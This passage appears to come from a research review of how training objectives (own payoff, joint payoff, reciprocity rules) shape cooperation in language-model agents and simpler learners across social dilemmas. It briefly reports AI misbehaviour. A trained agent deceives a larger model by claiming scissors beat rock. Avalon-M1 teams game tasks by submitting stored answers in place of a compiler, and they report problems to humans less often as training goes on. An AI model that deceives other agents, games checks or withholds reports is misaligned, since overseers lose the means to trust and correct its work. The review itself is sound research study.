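Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on their own reward, in self-play. They ran groups of games with the same random events, such as the same hands. They calculated each turn's *advantage* as the agent's reward from that point on minus the average in the other games of the group. Training made the text that the agent produced in that turn more likely if the advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative.

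All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the mutual-defection level and gradually fell to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before adopting it, while the Llama and Gemma models started out poorly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands and then asked for all ten coins.

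These models therefore became greedier despite their human-like habits, as Q-learners had in Sandholm and Crites's experiments. Like the Q-learners, they learned independently, and each step toward greedier play increased their reward.

### Language models trained on the sum of rewards

The payoffs in Trust-and-Split can be reduced to four numbers, like those in the prisoner's dilemma, if each agent either always asks for all the coins or asks for them only when it holds the winning hand. If both always ask for all the coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the agent with the winning hand and 5 to the other. Each agent holds the winning hand half the time, so its average is 27.5 points. If both ask only when they hold the winning hand, the winner gets 100 points and the loser gets none, so each averages 50.

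An agent that gives way when it holds the losing hand gives up 5 points, and its partner gains 50. Each agent holds the losing hand in half of the rounds, so giving way loses it 2.5 points per round on average and gives its partner 25. The game is thus a donation game with b = 25 and c = 2.5, with 27.5 points added to each player's payoff. In the usual notation, T is 52.5, R is 50, P is 27.5 and S is 25. The two players' total is 100 if both give way, 77.5 if one does and 55 if neither does, so both conditions hold. Giving way is the better choice for an agent that puts any weight above 0.1 on its partner's payoff, and the joint-payoff objective puts a weight of 1 on it.

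Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on this objective by replacing each agent's reward with the sum of both agents' rewards. They left the rest of the method unchanged. Over eight training runs, these agents averaged 49.9 points each in self-play, almost the maximum of 50. Agents trained on their own reward averaged 27.5, exactly what two agents get when both always ask for everything.

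When Piche and colleagues paired own-payoff agents with joint-payoff agents, the own-payoff agents earned 50.6 points and the joint-payoff agents only 17.5. The joint-payoff agents would have earned 10 points more by being greedy too. But giving way served their objective, because it produced a joint payoff of 68.1, compared with 55 under mutual greed. Training them against partners that were always greedy would therefore not have taught them to stop giving way.

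The joint-payoff agents also earned fewer points than they could have. An agent that gave way only when it held the losing hand would have earned 25 points against a partner that always asked for everything. The trained agents must sometimes have misjudged who should get the coins, possibly because they had learned to exchange messages only with copies of themselves, and the greedy agents had learned to write differently.

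Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of rewards only in Trust-and-Split. For the other two games, they wrote simple programs that always cooperated. In Split No-Comm, the cooperative program earned 68.3 points against a greedy program, which earned 141.7. Two greedy programs earned 82.5 each, so against a greedy opponent, the cooperative program earned 14.2 points less than a greedy one did. Because the cooperative program wasn't trained, we can't tell from these scores whether training on the joint payoff would produce unconditional cooperation.

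### Training that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a form of learning-aware training that needs much less computation than LOLA. It assumes that the partner tends to choose actions that pay it well, and uses this to work out how the agent can raise its own payoff. The training signal for each turn gains a second term. Leaving out discounting, it becomes

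own advantage + β × (sum of own earlier advantages) × partner's advantage

where β sets the strength of the new term. If the agent has recently done well, the sum in brackets is positive, and training reinforces actions that help the partner. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative, and training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The bracketed sum thus works like a partner weight that changes with the partner's behavior, pushing the agent toward joint payoff after good treatment and toward payoff difference after bad treatment.

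In the prisoner's dilemma, most agents trained this way learned to behave like tit-for-tat. They averaged 2.96 points per round with each other in a smaller test of three runs. When β was 0, which removes the new term, the average was 1.0. The agents played half their training games against stored earlier versions of themselves. This variety mattered most in Split No-Comm, where agents trained without it became greedy.

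The table compares the three kinds of agent in Trust-and-Split. Each score is an average over eight training runs.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's points | Partner's points | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Joint payoff | Joint payoff | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Joint payoff | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
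| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint payoff | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

Against greedy partners, the Advantage Alignment agents scored only 1.3 points less than they would have by playing greedily. In self-play, they scored 8.3 points less than the joint-payoff agents. Much of that shortfall came from two of the eight training runs, which failed and ended in greedy play. If those two averaged 27.5 points, the other six must have averaged about 46.3, not far below the joint-payoff agents' 49.9.

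The failed runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents seem to exploit joint-payoff agents, earning 44.9 points to their 37.1. If two of the eight agents played like the own-payoff agents, those two would account for the whole difference, and the successful agents may not have exploited anyone in this game. They could still be opportunistic elsewhere, because Advantage Alignment agents earned 134 points in Split No-Comm against the always-cooperate program's 102.7.

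Piche and colleagues then fixed a partner's strategy and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to use little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat. In one case it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up the coins. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate. This test is harder than pairing agents that were trained separately. They did not run it on the joint-payoff agents, which might have earned even less than 17.5 points.

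The method does not yet work reliably on other models. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. Simply telling a model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two games about dividing items.

### Total payoff against protection

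Joint-payoff training gives the highest total when every agent has it, and reciprocal training gives up some of that total in return for protection. The same tradeoff appeared in an earlier experiment with agents that were not language models. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used the game Coins, in which two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up. If an agent picks up a coin of the other agent's color, the other agent loses 2 points. They also adapted the video game Pong so that a player who scored earned 1 point and the opponent lost 2, which makes it best for both players to keep the ball in play.

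In each game, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one policy on own payoff and another on joint payoff. They then built a switching agent that starts with the joint-payoff policy and estimates how much its partner has gained by defecting. Once the gain passes a threshold, the agent uses the own-payoff policy long enough to make the defection unprofitable, then returns to cooperation.

In the table, "loss" is how many fewer points an agent earns against an own-payoff agent than another own-payoff agent would in its place. The reciprocal agent is the Advantage Alignment agent in Trust-and-Split and the switching agent in the other two games.

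| Game | Own payoff, self-play | Joint payoff, self-play | Joint payoff, loss | Reciprocal agent, self-play | Reciprocal agent, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 49.9 | 10.0 | 41.6 | 1.3 |
| Coins | 2 | 68 | 58 | 63 | 16 |
| Adapted Pong | −7 | −1 | 18 | −2 | 1 |

In Coins, the switching agent kept 92 percent of what joint-payoff training had gained over own-payoff training and avoided 72 percent of the loss. The Advantage Alignment agents kept 63 percent of the gain and avoided 87 percent of the loss. The switching agent contains the joint-payoff policy and uses it until something goes wrong, which may be why it kept so much of the gain in self-play. An Advantage Alignment agent has to learn cooperation and retaliation together.

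Whether a joint-payoff agent or an Advantage Alignment agent earns more depends on its partners. Suppose that in Trust-and-Split a fraction f of an agent's partners were trained the same way as the agent and the rest are own-payoff agents. A joint-payoff agent then averages 49.9f + 17.5(1 − f) points and an Advantage Alignment agent averages 41.6f + 26.2(1 − f), so the joint-payoff agent earns more if f is above about 0.51. Counting only the six successful Advantage Alignment runs would shrink the joint-payoff agent's lead in self-play and raise this threshold.

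This calculation treats the partners' strategies as fixed. If the partners can learn, retaliation can also lead them to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new own-payoff agents in Coins against agents with fixed policies. The new agents learned to exploit a joint-payoff agent but to cooperate with the switching agent, and both players earned more as a result.

Morri and colleagues obtained a similar result with a different threat. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move, then estimates the partner's payoff by computing what it would earn itself in the partner's place. It trains two policies, one to maximize its own payoff plus a multiple of this estimate and the other to maximize its own payoff minus a multiple of it. In a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that used only the first policy earned 0.7 points per round, while its own-payoff partner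 earned 3.7. When the agent switched temporarily to the second policy after each apparent defection by its partner, the two players' total rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6. Two own-payoff learners earned a total of 2. A policy close to the payoff-difference objective can therefore support cooperation, provided the agent uses it only as a temporary punishment.

### The missing three-way comparison

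No published study appears to have trained one learner on own payoff, payoff difference and joint payoff in turn and compared the results. The closest is by Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They gave four agents the same learning method but different objectives, each defined by an angle θ:

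objective = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff

Dividing the objective by cos θ gives the partner's payoff a weight of tan θ, relative to a weight of 1 on the agent's own payoff. Joint payoff corresponds to an angle of 45° and payoff difference to −45°. Madhushani and colleagues used −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, which give partner weights of about −0.27, 0, 1.73 and 3.73. Their competitive agent was therefore only mildly competitive, and both prosocial agents were trained with more weight on the partner's points than on their own.

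The agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which they walked around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" resources before each encounter. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. Agents with larger angles cooperated more, and each agent mostly cooperated or mostly defected regardless of what its partner did. This fits the single-round thresholds, since two of the weights lie below 1/4 and the other two above 2/3. Madhushani and colleagues then trained an own-payoff agent against these four. Since none of them reciprocated, it learned to defect against everyone, and it kept defecting when tested with new partners that did reciprocate.

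Other studies leave out one of the objectives. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) used only angles from 0° to 90°, which excludes competitive agents. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test games, keeps the payoffs fixed and offers three rewards: the agent's own payoff, a version adjusted for how much the agents depend on each other, and the average payoff of all agents, which for two players is half the joint payoff. Morri and colleagues tested own-payoff learners and trained policies that approximate joint payoff and payoff difference. But they report no self-play results for the policy that subtracts the partner's payoff, so the three can't be compared on equal terms.

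The comparison therefore relies on separate studies, which differ in more than the objective. Tennant and colleagues compared own payoff with joint payoff in Q-learners, and Piche and colleagues did so in language models. Kumar and colleagues compared own payoff with payoff difference by evolving written rules in a grid world. Within each study, we can attribute a change in behavior to the objective with some confidence. But a difference between the joint-payoff agents in one study and the payoff-difference agents in another could equally come from the game, the learning method or the partners.

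## Do agents trained on a shared reward cooperate in games they were not trained on?

Piche and colleagues' joint-payoff models learned to give way to each other in Trust-and-Split, the game they were trained on, but they might not cooperate in an unfamiliar game. Training on a joint payoff teaches an agent which actions raised the total payoff in its training games, but does not necessarily teach it a general concern for other players.

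### Why cooperation might not carry over

Different rules can earn the same reward. Suppose two copies of an agent play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt calls cooperation "A". They get the highest joint payoff, 6 points per round, if both always pick A, if both play tit-for-tat, or if both work out which move gives the largest total. Joint-payoff training rewards these three rules equally, so it doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

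In other games, the rules lead to different choices. In a three-player volunteer's dilemma, everyone might get 10 points if at least one player volunteers, while each volunteer loses 4. The total is 26 with one volunteer but only 18 with three. An agent that tries to maximize the total should therefore volunteer only if it expects that nobody else will, whereas an agent with a habit of cooperating will volunteer every time.

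When every member of a team receives the team's total reward, an agent that acts only to raise its own reward behaves just like one that values its teammates' success. The two would behave differently only in a game where helping others lowers the agent's own payoff.

### A team with one reward

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter language model on a shared reward of this kind, then tested it on group games it had not been trained on. For each task, one copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight more copies as specialists. The copies worked on shared files and posted to a message board.

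Zarov and colleagues added up the agents' rewards on each task and compared the total with those from other attempts at the same task. If a team did better than average, training raised the probability of everything its members had written. They did not divide the credit among the agents, so an idle specialist in a successful team got as much as the one that solved the problem.

The 147 training environments were mostly professional tasks in fields such as software, science, finance and medicine. Teams rebuilt software libraries in another programming language, managed investments and wrote research reports. Each attempt had a time limit, so a team could earn more by working in parallel. Since each agent's reward was the team's total, no agent had to choose between its own reward and the team's.

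The agents became more helpful to each other during training. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10 percent of team attempts early in training and in nearly 60 percent near the end. A shared reward should have this effect, because a teammate's progress counts as much as the agent's own. But these agents gave up nothing by helping, so we can't infer from their helpfulness what they would do in a social dilemma.

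### The same model in unfamiliar group games

Zarov and colleagues ran the group games on versions of the model saved between step 50 of training and the final step, 200.

In the stag hunt, eight agents chose between stag and hare in each of three rounds. Hunting stag succeeded only if at least six agents did it, while choosing hare always earned 4 tokens. The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98 percent to 56 percent over training, and the average number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

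As this happened, the agents referred more often in their reasoning to the guaranteed payoff from hare and worried that too few others would hunt. They did not express more self-interest. In one game at step 180, four agents hunted stag in the first round and failed, and others then reasoned that hare was the safer choice. An agent that valued all eight players' tokens equally could have made the same choice. If it expected only four others to hunt, it would lose 4 tokens by joining them, and the group would still be one hunter short.

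The fall in stag hunting is therefore weak evidence that the agents cared less about the total. A loss of confidence in one another would explain it at least as well. The number of successful hunts also supports this explanation. If each agent had independently hunted 56 percent of the time, at least six would have hunted in only about 24 percent of rounds. Hunts actually succeeded in 49 percent of rounds, so some groups probably kept hunting together while others gave up.

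The public goods game provides clearer evidence. Without punishment, agents contributed 49 percent of their tokens at step 50, 81 percent at step 100 and 31 percent at step 150. Contributions then partly recovered, to between 50 and 53 percent in the last three versions tested. Agents in every version contributed generously at the start of each game, but from step 150 onward contributions tended to collapse during the game. Nobody contributed anything in the final round in 71 percent of games from step 150 onward, compared with 23 percent at step 100.

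A joint-payoff agent might withhold tokens early in a game to discipline free-riders and so raise the total later. It has no reason to withhold them in the final round, when every contribution still raises the total. If the agents knew they were in the final round when they withheld tokens, they can't have been maximizing the joint payoff.

When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 percent throughout training. Contributing under threat of punishment doesn't require concern for others, since Kumar and colleagues' free-riders also learned to do so while pursuing only their own faction's score.

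In another game, agents could keep their tokens, give them to their own team, spend them against a rival team, or put them in a pool that benefited all eight players. At step 50, they spent 56 percent of their tokens against the rival team. This fell to about 2 percent around step 150 and ended at 10 to 12 percent. The share they kept rose from 20 percent to between 47 and 58 percent, and the share they gave their own team also rose. The shared pool never received more than 1 percent. The agents acted as if the partner weight on their rivals' payoffs had risen from below 0 to nearly 0, but had not continued toward the 1 of a joint-payoff objective.

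Other forms of cooperation held up better. When the agents shared a fishery, they asked for close to the sustainable quota at every stage of training, and the fish stock never collapsed. In a scenario where two of eight crew members had to leave so that the air would last for the other six, enough left in time in all 270 runs up to training step 190. At step 200, two of 30 crews ran out of air because most of the agents chosen by lot refused to go and nobody else volunteered.

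In three separate safety scenarios, the agents consistently refused to take harmful actions, but in two of them they reported problems to humans less often as training went on.

### Why the shared reward may not be the cause

These results show how one model changed during training on a shared reward, but not that the shared reward caused the changes. Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparable model to do the same tasks alone, or with each agent receiving only its own reward. Their group-game results also begin at step 50, so they don't show how the model played before this training.

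The public goods results don't follow a steady trend either, even though the reward was shared throughout. Contributions rose by 32 percentage points between steps 50 and 100, then fell by 50 points between steps 100 and 150. At step 200, they were not significantly different from their level at step 50. The apparent effect of the shared reward therefore depends on which steps are compared, and with a single training run, it is hard to know whether these swings would happen again.

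Other features of the training could also have affected cooperation. For long-running wealth-building tasks, such as trading, the researchers used a separate training rule meant to make agents more risk-averse. An agent that learned caution from trading might also prefer the guaranteed payoff in a stag hunt, although nobody has tested this explanation.

Some agents also learned to exploit flaws in the tasks. In one case, a team that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code, submitted a table of stored answers instead. Zarov and colleagues fixed these flaws as they found them, and cite earlier evidence that a model that learns to cheat this way can behave worse in unrelated settings. A model trained on individual rewards could have learned the same habits.

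### Fine-tuning language models on the dilemma itself

Tennant and colleagues, whose Q-learners appeared earlier, later fine-tuned language models on a social dilemma, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using explicit moral rewards instead of human ratings of the models' answers. A utilitarian reward depended on the players' total payoff from a move, and a deontological reward depended on whether the move itself broke a moral rule.

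This tests the joint-payoff objective more directly than Avalon-M1's training does, because a model with the utilitarian reward had to give up some of its own points to raise the total. Training could therefore distinguish maximizing the total from maximizing the model's own score. The moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the moral strategies carried over to several other matrix games (games defined by a small payoff table, like the prisoner's dilemma).

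*MoralReason* (2025) disputes how much this shows about generalization, objecting that the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training game. A model could do well on such tests by learning to recognize the cooperative move in a payoff table. Better evidence would come from games in which cooperating and raising the total payoff require different moves. One example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 3, 0 and −1, where taking turns defecting gives a higher total than steady cooperation.

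*Pedagogical Games* tested for transfer to settings much further from the training games. A language model fine-tuned with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35 percent fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments, but only when it trained on repeated public goods games and the complexity of the training environment suited its abilities. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect.

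The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game of this sort, so moral training on it may carry over to games with similar payoff tables without changing behavior more widely. One possible reason is that two players can do well by copying each other, but copying is a less useful guide in a group where only some members contribute. The 35 percent figure is the largest reduction, not an average, and taking fewer harmful actions isn't the same as cooperating in a social dilemma.

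### How much other training changes cooperation

Language models can change how much they cooperate even when nobody trains them on game payoffs. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, followed seven families of publicly released models through three stages of training:

1. The *base* model had learned only to predict text.
2. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trained it to imitate examples of good responses.
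3. A final stage rewarded preferred or successful responses.

Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas. The next table shows how often they cooperated in five of these games when they could see up to 40 previous rounds. The figures are averages over the seven families and four payoff settings per game.

| Game | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After the final stage |
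|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource that players can overuse | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Three-player donation game | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Group project that needs enough contributors | 87% | 76% | 78% |

In every game, most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning, when the models only imitated examples. The 40-percentage-point drop in the donation game is close to the 42-point drop in Avalon-M1's stag hunting. The two figures come from different games and models, but they show that a change of this size does not require a shared reward.

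Part of the overall decline in cooperation may come from models becoming more sensitive to what they lose by cooperating, rather than giving less weight to others' payoffs. Base models hardly responded to the payoffs. When the return on each contribution to the public good was halved, their contribution rate fell only from 60 to 57 percent. After the final stage of training, the same change lowered the rate from 42 to 31 percent. In the volunteer's dilemma, fewer volunteers can also raise the total payoff, because one volunteer is enough.

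Seeing a longer history also made the trained models less cooperative. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of visible rounds from two to 40, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and 11 in models from the final stage. These averages cover the five games in the table and a game about trust. Liu and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which one agent defects, its partner cooperates less in response, and neither readily resumes cooperating. The same process could explain why later versions of Avalon-M1 contributed generously at the start of the public goods game and then stopped.

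They also gave models fixed records of earlier play, so that a model's own past choices could not affect what it saw. In a public goods game, showing these records lowered contributions by 12 to 22 percentage points, even when the prompt said the current round was the last. Across a wider set of records, telling models that the game was ending, rather than likely to continue, barely changed their average contribution. If Avalon-M1 behaves similarly, its agents may have given nothing in the final round because of what had happened earlier rather than because they knew the game was ending.

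The same training can raise cooperation in one test and lower it in another. After the final training stage, models cooperated 8.6 percentage points more in a single-round public goods game than they had after supervised fine-tuning, but 0.8 points less in the 200-round version. Liu and colleagues followed one model family through seven training stages and found that a later stage, which used reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, raised average cooperation in both single-round and repeated games.

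A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a payoff objective from the effects of the other training that comes with it. The problem is worse in self-play because the model's partners change along with it, and a small change in how it responds to defection can grow over many rounds.

To measure the effect of Avalon-M1's shared reward, researchers would need to train a second model from the same starting point, on the same tasks and in the same teams, but reward each agent only for its own results. They would also need to repeat both runs several times. If stag hunting fell just as far in the second model, the shared reward could not explain the decline.

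## Can an agent trained to value its partner's payoff earn more for itself?

In two sets of simulations, agents trained on certain objectives that take account of the partner earned more for themselves than agents trained on their own payoff. Selfish partners exploited the joint-payoff agents described so far, but the successful objective in each set gives an agent little reason to keep cooperating with a partner that always defects.

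### Evolving players with two goals

Finocchiaro and Mathias (2020), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Cooperative Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, evolved players on six measures of success, then judged every player by its own score. The game's payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Name | What evolution rewarded |
|---|---|
| Self | A high own score |
| Min-Diff | A small absolute gap between the scores (the fairness objective) |
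| Selfish | A high own score and a low opponent's score |
| Communal | A high own score and a high opponent's score |
| Cooperative | A high own score and many rounds of mutual cooperation |
| Selfless | A high opponent's score and many rounds of mutual cooperation |

The last four are pairs of separate goals, which Finocchiaro and Mathias handled as Mittal and Deb did in their search. Finocchiaro and Mathias did not test the sum of the two scores as a single goal. They also left out payoff difference, because Mittal and Deb had found it weaker than the Selfish pair.

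Each player had one of four encodings. The first was a 64-entry table that set the next move from both players' last three moves. The second was an 8-entry table that used only the opponent's last three moves. The third was a variant of the second that held probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed moves. The fourth was a 16-state machine that changed state after each of the opponent's moves. Players trained either against 17 fixed strategies, about half of which never defect first, or against the other evolving players. The six measures, four encodings and two sets of training opponents gave 48 types of player.

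Each setting had 32 training runs of 5,000 generations, with matches of 150 rounds. Finocchiaro and Mathias then held 1,000 tournaments among the 48 evolved types and the 17 fixed strategies. Players of the same type never met, so no type could score well just by cooperating with itself.

The type with the highest average score was Cooperative, used the 64-entry table and trained against other evolving players. Cooperative types made up only eight of the 65 types but took six of the top 15 places. An even spread would have given them about two.

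Part of this success may come from having any second goal at all. Selfish players also ranked above Self players, although their second goal was to keep the opponent's payoff low. Comparing Cooperative players with Selfish players avoids this problem because both have two goals, and Cooperative players often did better. In separate tournaments for each of the four encodings, among players trained against the fixed strategies, Cooperative players came first in two and were the second-best evolved type in another.

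To pick the finalists of each type, the researchers pooled the best players from all 32 runs, kept the 160 with the highest own scores, and drew ten at random for each tournament. The result therefore applies when a designer evolves players on one objective and then selects among them by own score.

### Counting mutual cooperation is not the same as summing payoffs

The second goal of the Cooperative pair counts the rounds in which both players cooperate, which is not the same as measuring joint payoff. A player that cooperates with a defector, instead of defecting too, raises the joint payoff from 2 to 5 but adds nothing to this count.

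Two players might behave identically except against always-defect, where one defects and the other cooperates. Their counts of mutual cooperation are equal, but the one that defects scores higher, so it eliminates the other under the Cooperative pair. Under the Communal pair, neither eliminates the other, because the one that cooperates gives its opponent more points. Selection on the Cooperative pair can therefore remove the unconditional generosity that made joint-payoff agents easy to exploit.

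To test whether defectors would harm the training, Finocchiaro and Mathias added 30 or 120 constant defectors to the training opponents of players with the 64-entry table. The added defectors had no significant effect on the players' later ranks or average scores.

Mutual cooperation did so badly as the only goal that the paper omits the results. This is probably because a player with only this goal gains nothing by defecting against a constant defector, since the count of mutual cooperation stays at 0 either way. It also needs the goal of a high score for itself to stop giving points away.

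The advantage also disappeared when players made mistakes. Finocchiaro and Mathias repeated the training and the tournaments with a 5 percent chance of reversing each move, and the top five types were all Self or Selfish. At that rate, at least one of the two players' moves is reversed in about one round in ten, which repeatedly interrupts cooperation. Harper and colleagues' trained players fell even further in the rankings when there was noise.

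*The Life Game*, by Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues, gives some further support for conditional cooperation. Agents played 200 rounds, each a new two-player game with random payoffs. The paper's own agent began by trusting its partner to choose the action that was best for both, and stopped cooperating in games of a given type once the partner had failed to do so. It ranked first of 54 on own score, averaging 5.836 against 5.831 for the runner-up, an agent written by a student. Versions that restored trust after some good behavior scored between 5.689 and 5.757. About three-quarters of the student agents ended up in the agent's least trustworthy category, which helps to explain why these versions did worse. The winning agent's lead was tiny, however, and it was programmed rather than trained.

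### A rule that switches between joint payoff and fairness

McAvoy and colleagues studied learning instead of evolved tables. Under their "fairness-mediated team learning" rule, mentioned earlier, an agent pursues joint payoff when the two scores are close and fairness when they are not.

At each step, the agent considers a small random change to its five cooperation probabilities. It then picks one of the two objectives at random and keeps the change only if that objective improves. The probability of picking joint payoff is

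exp(−gap² / 2σ²)

where the gap is the current difference between the two players' average scores and σ is the agent's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the agent picks joint payoff every time when the gap is 0, 61 percent of the time when it is 0.1, and only 1 percent of the time when it is 0.3.

The main test was a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2. McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of learners with random strategies and let them learn until neither had changed its strategy for 10,000 steps. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6 percent of runs, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When one of the two used the mixed rule, more than 99 percent of runs reached full or nearly full cooperation.

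### How the mixed rule leads a selfish partner out of mutual defection

The rule also works if both players begin by always defecting, a position that two selfish learners never escaped. The escape goes as follows, with figures worked out for the same donation game:

1. Both players score 0, so there is no gap and the agent pursues joint payoff. If it cooperates occasionally, it loses 1 point each time and its partner gains 2. The total rises, so the agent keeps the change.
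2. The selfish partner goes on defecting. Once the agent cooperates in 10 percent of rounds, it averages −0.1 and its partner 0.2. The gap is now 0.3, so the agent almost always pursues fairness, which leads it to cooperate less with a defector.
3. The random changes also affect how the agent would respond if its partner cooperated. These responses make no difference to the scores while the partner always defects, so they drift. Sooner or later, the agent is much more likely to cooperate after a cooperation than after a defection.
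4. When the difference between those two probabilities exceeds 1/2, the ratio of cost to benefit, cooperating raises the partner's own payoff. The selfish partner starts to cooperate for its own sake.
5. Returning this cooperation raises the joint payoff, and withholding it after a defection keeps the gap small. The pair moves toward full cooperation.

A selfish agent cannot take the first step, cooperating with a constant defector, because that lowers its own score. The agent with the mixed rule loses a little early on but recovers the loss when its partner adapts.

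McAvoy and colleagues tested whether the rule needs both joint payoff and fairness by pairing agents that followed simpler rules with a selfish learner. Selfish learners exploited agents that pursued only joint payoff. An agent that pursued only fairness scored roughly the same as its partner, but both often scored low because they defected much of the time. An agent that combined fairness with its own payoff did little better than two selfish learners. Pursuing joint payoff leads the agent to offer cooperation, which fairness makes conditional on how its partner plays.

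### Other games

The next table shows how often pairs of learners came close to the highest possible total in other games.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Two selfish learners | Mixed rule and selfish learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (donation game) | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 6% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 9, 3, 0, −1 | 5% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating alone lowers the total | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3% | 20% |
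| Stag hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag hunt, cooperating alone lowers the total | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 38% | 60% |
| Snowdrift | 4, 3, −1, 0 | 25% | 98% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | 9, 3, −1, 0 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Hero game | 2, 1, 0, 3 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the *snowdrift game*, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating. The *hero game* is a version of the battle of the sexes in which the players' combined payoff is highest when they make different moves.

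The mixed rule does worst when T + S is less than 2P, the condition that can also trap two joint-payoff agents in mutual defection. In that case, neither joint payoff nor fairness gives the agent a reason to start cooperating. The rule still helps in such games because it makes learners that start from random strategies less likely to fall into mutual defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 9, 3, 0 and −1, a pair earns the highest total by taking turns getting the 9, but a joint-payoff agent's objective is the same whichever player gets it. The fairness part of the mixed rule gives agents a reason to share it, and pairs trained with that rule learned to alternate, averaging 4 points each.

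Equal scores are not a good standard of fairness when the two players' payoffs differ by design. McAvoy and colleagues tried a donation game in which one player could receive 2 points from its partner's cooperation and the other 5. They had to change the rule so that each agent compared its payoff with what it would get if the two players swapped strategies. Over 99 percent of runs then reached a fair outcome with the highest total payoff.

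### When the mixed rule spreads, and when selfish learning persists

A learning rule that earns the pair a high score may not benefit the agent using it. To test this, McAvoy and colleagues had the two learning rules compete in a population. Players met at random and learned for a fixed number of steps, and the rule with the higher average payoff became more common, regardless of fairness or the joint payoff.

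In the donation game, the result depended on how long the players had to learn:

- **Fewer than about 20 steps.** Selfish learning earned more against either kind of partner. This is the designers' dilemma described earlier.
- **Between about 20 and 60 steps.** Each rule did better if it was already common enough.
- **More than about 60 steps.** The mixed rule earned more against either kind of partner. With enough time to learn, it took over a population in which only one player in 1,000 had started with it.

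In every game McAvoy and colleagues studied, the selfish learner scored at least as much as a partner that used the mixed rule. But in the donation game, an agent with the mixed rule earned close to 1 point per round against a selfish learner, while two selfish learners averaged less than 0.1 because so few pairs cooperated. Tit-for-tat similarly succeeded in Axelrod's tournament by earning a high total without outscoring any individual opponent.

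Selfish learning can persist in two of the games in the table, the hero game and the snowdrift game in which taking turns is best. Two selfish learners nearly always reach the highest total in these games, so the mixed rule can hardly raise it. They score equally in only 32 percent of runs of the hero game and 22 percent of runs of the snowdrift game, but each is as likely to get the larger share as the smaller one, so a selfish learner averages about as much as it would from equal shares. With few learning steps, selfish learning earned more than the mixed rule because agreeing on equal shares takes time. With many steps, the two rules earned almost the same.

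The comparison somewhat favored the mixed rule because, for most games, McAvoy and colleagues set σ to the value that earned the agent the most against a selfish learner, while selfish learning had no equivalent setting. They report similar results with σ = 0.25 in all the main examples, so the choice of σ probably does not explain the outcome. A bigger limitation is that selfish learning was the only rival. Learning-aware agents such as DUOS exploit simple selfish learners, and beating those learners does not show that the mixed rule would do well against agents that try to shape it.

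### People who gave up money to avoid an unequal result

McAvoy and colleagues also looked for signs of such a rule in people. They reanalyzed an experiment by Hilbe and others in which 60 students each played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, earning 10 cents a point. The students did not know that their opponent was a program.

Some students played against an *extortionate* program, which rewarded cooperation but kept most of the gains. Whatever the student did, the program's average score was three times as far above 1 point as the student's. Others played against a *generous* program, which took most of the loss when cooperation failed. Its average score was three times as far below 3 points as the student's.

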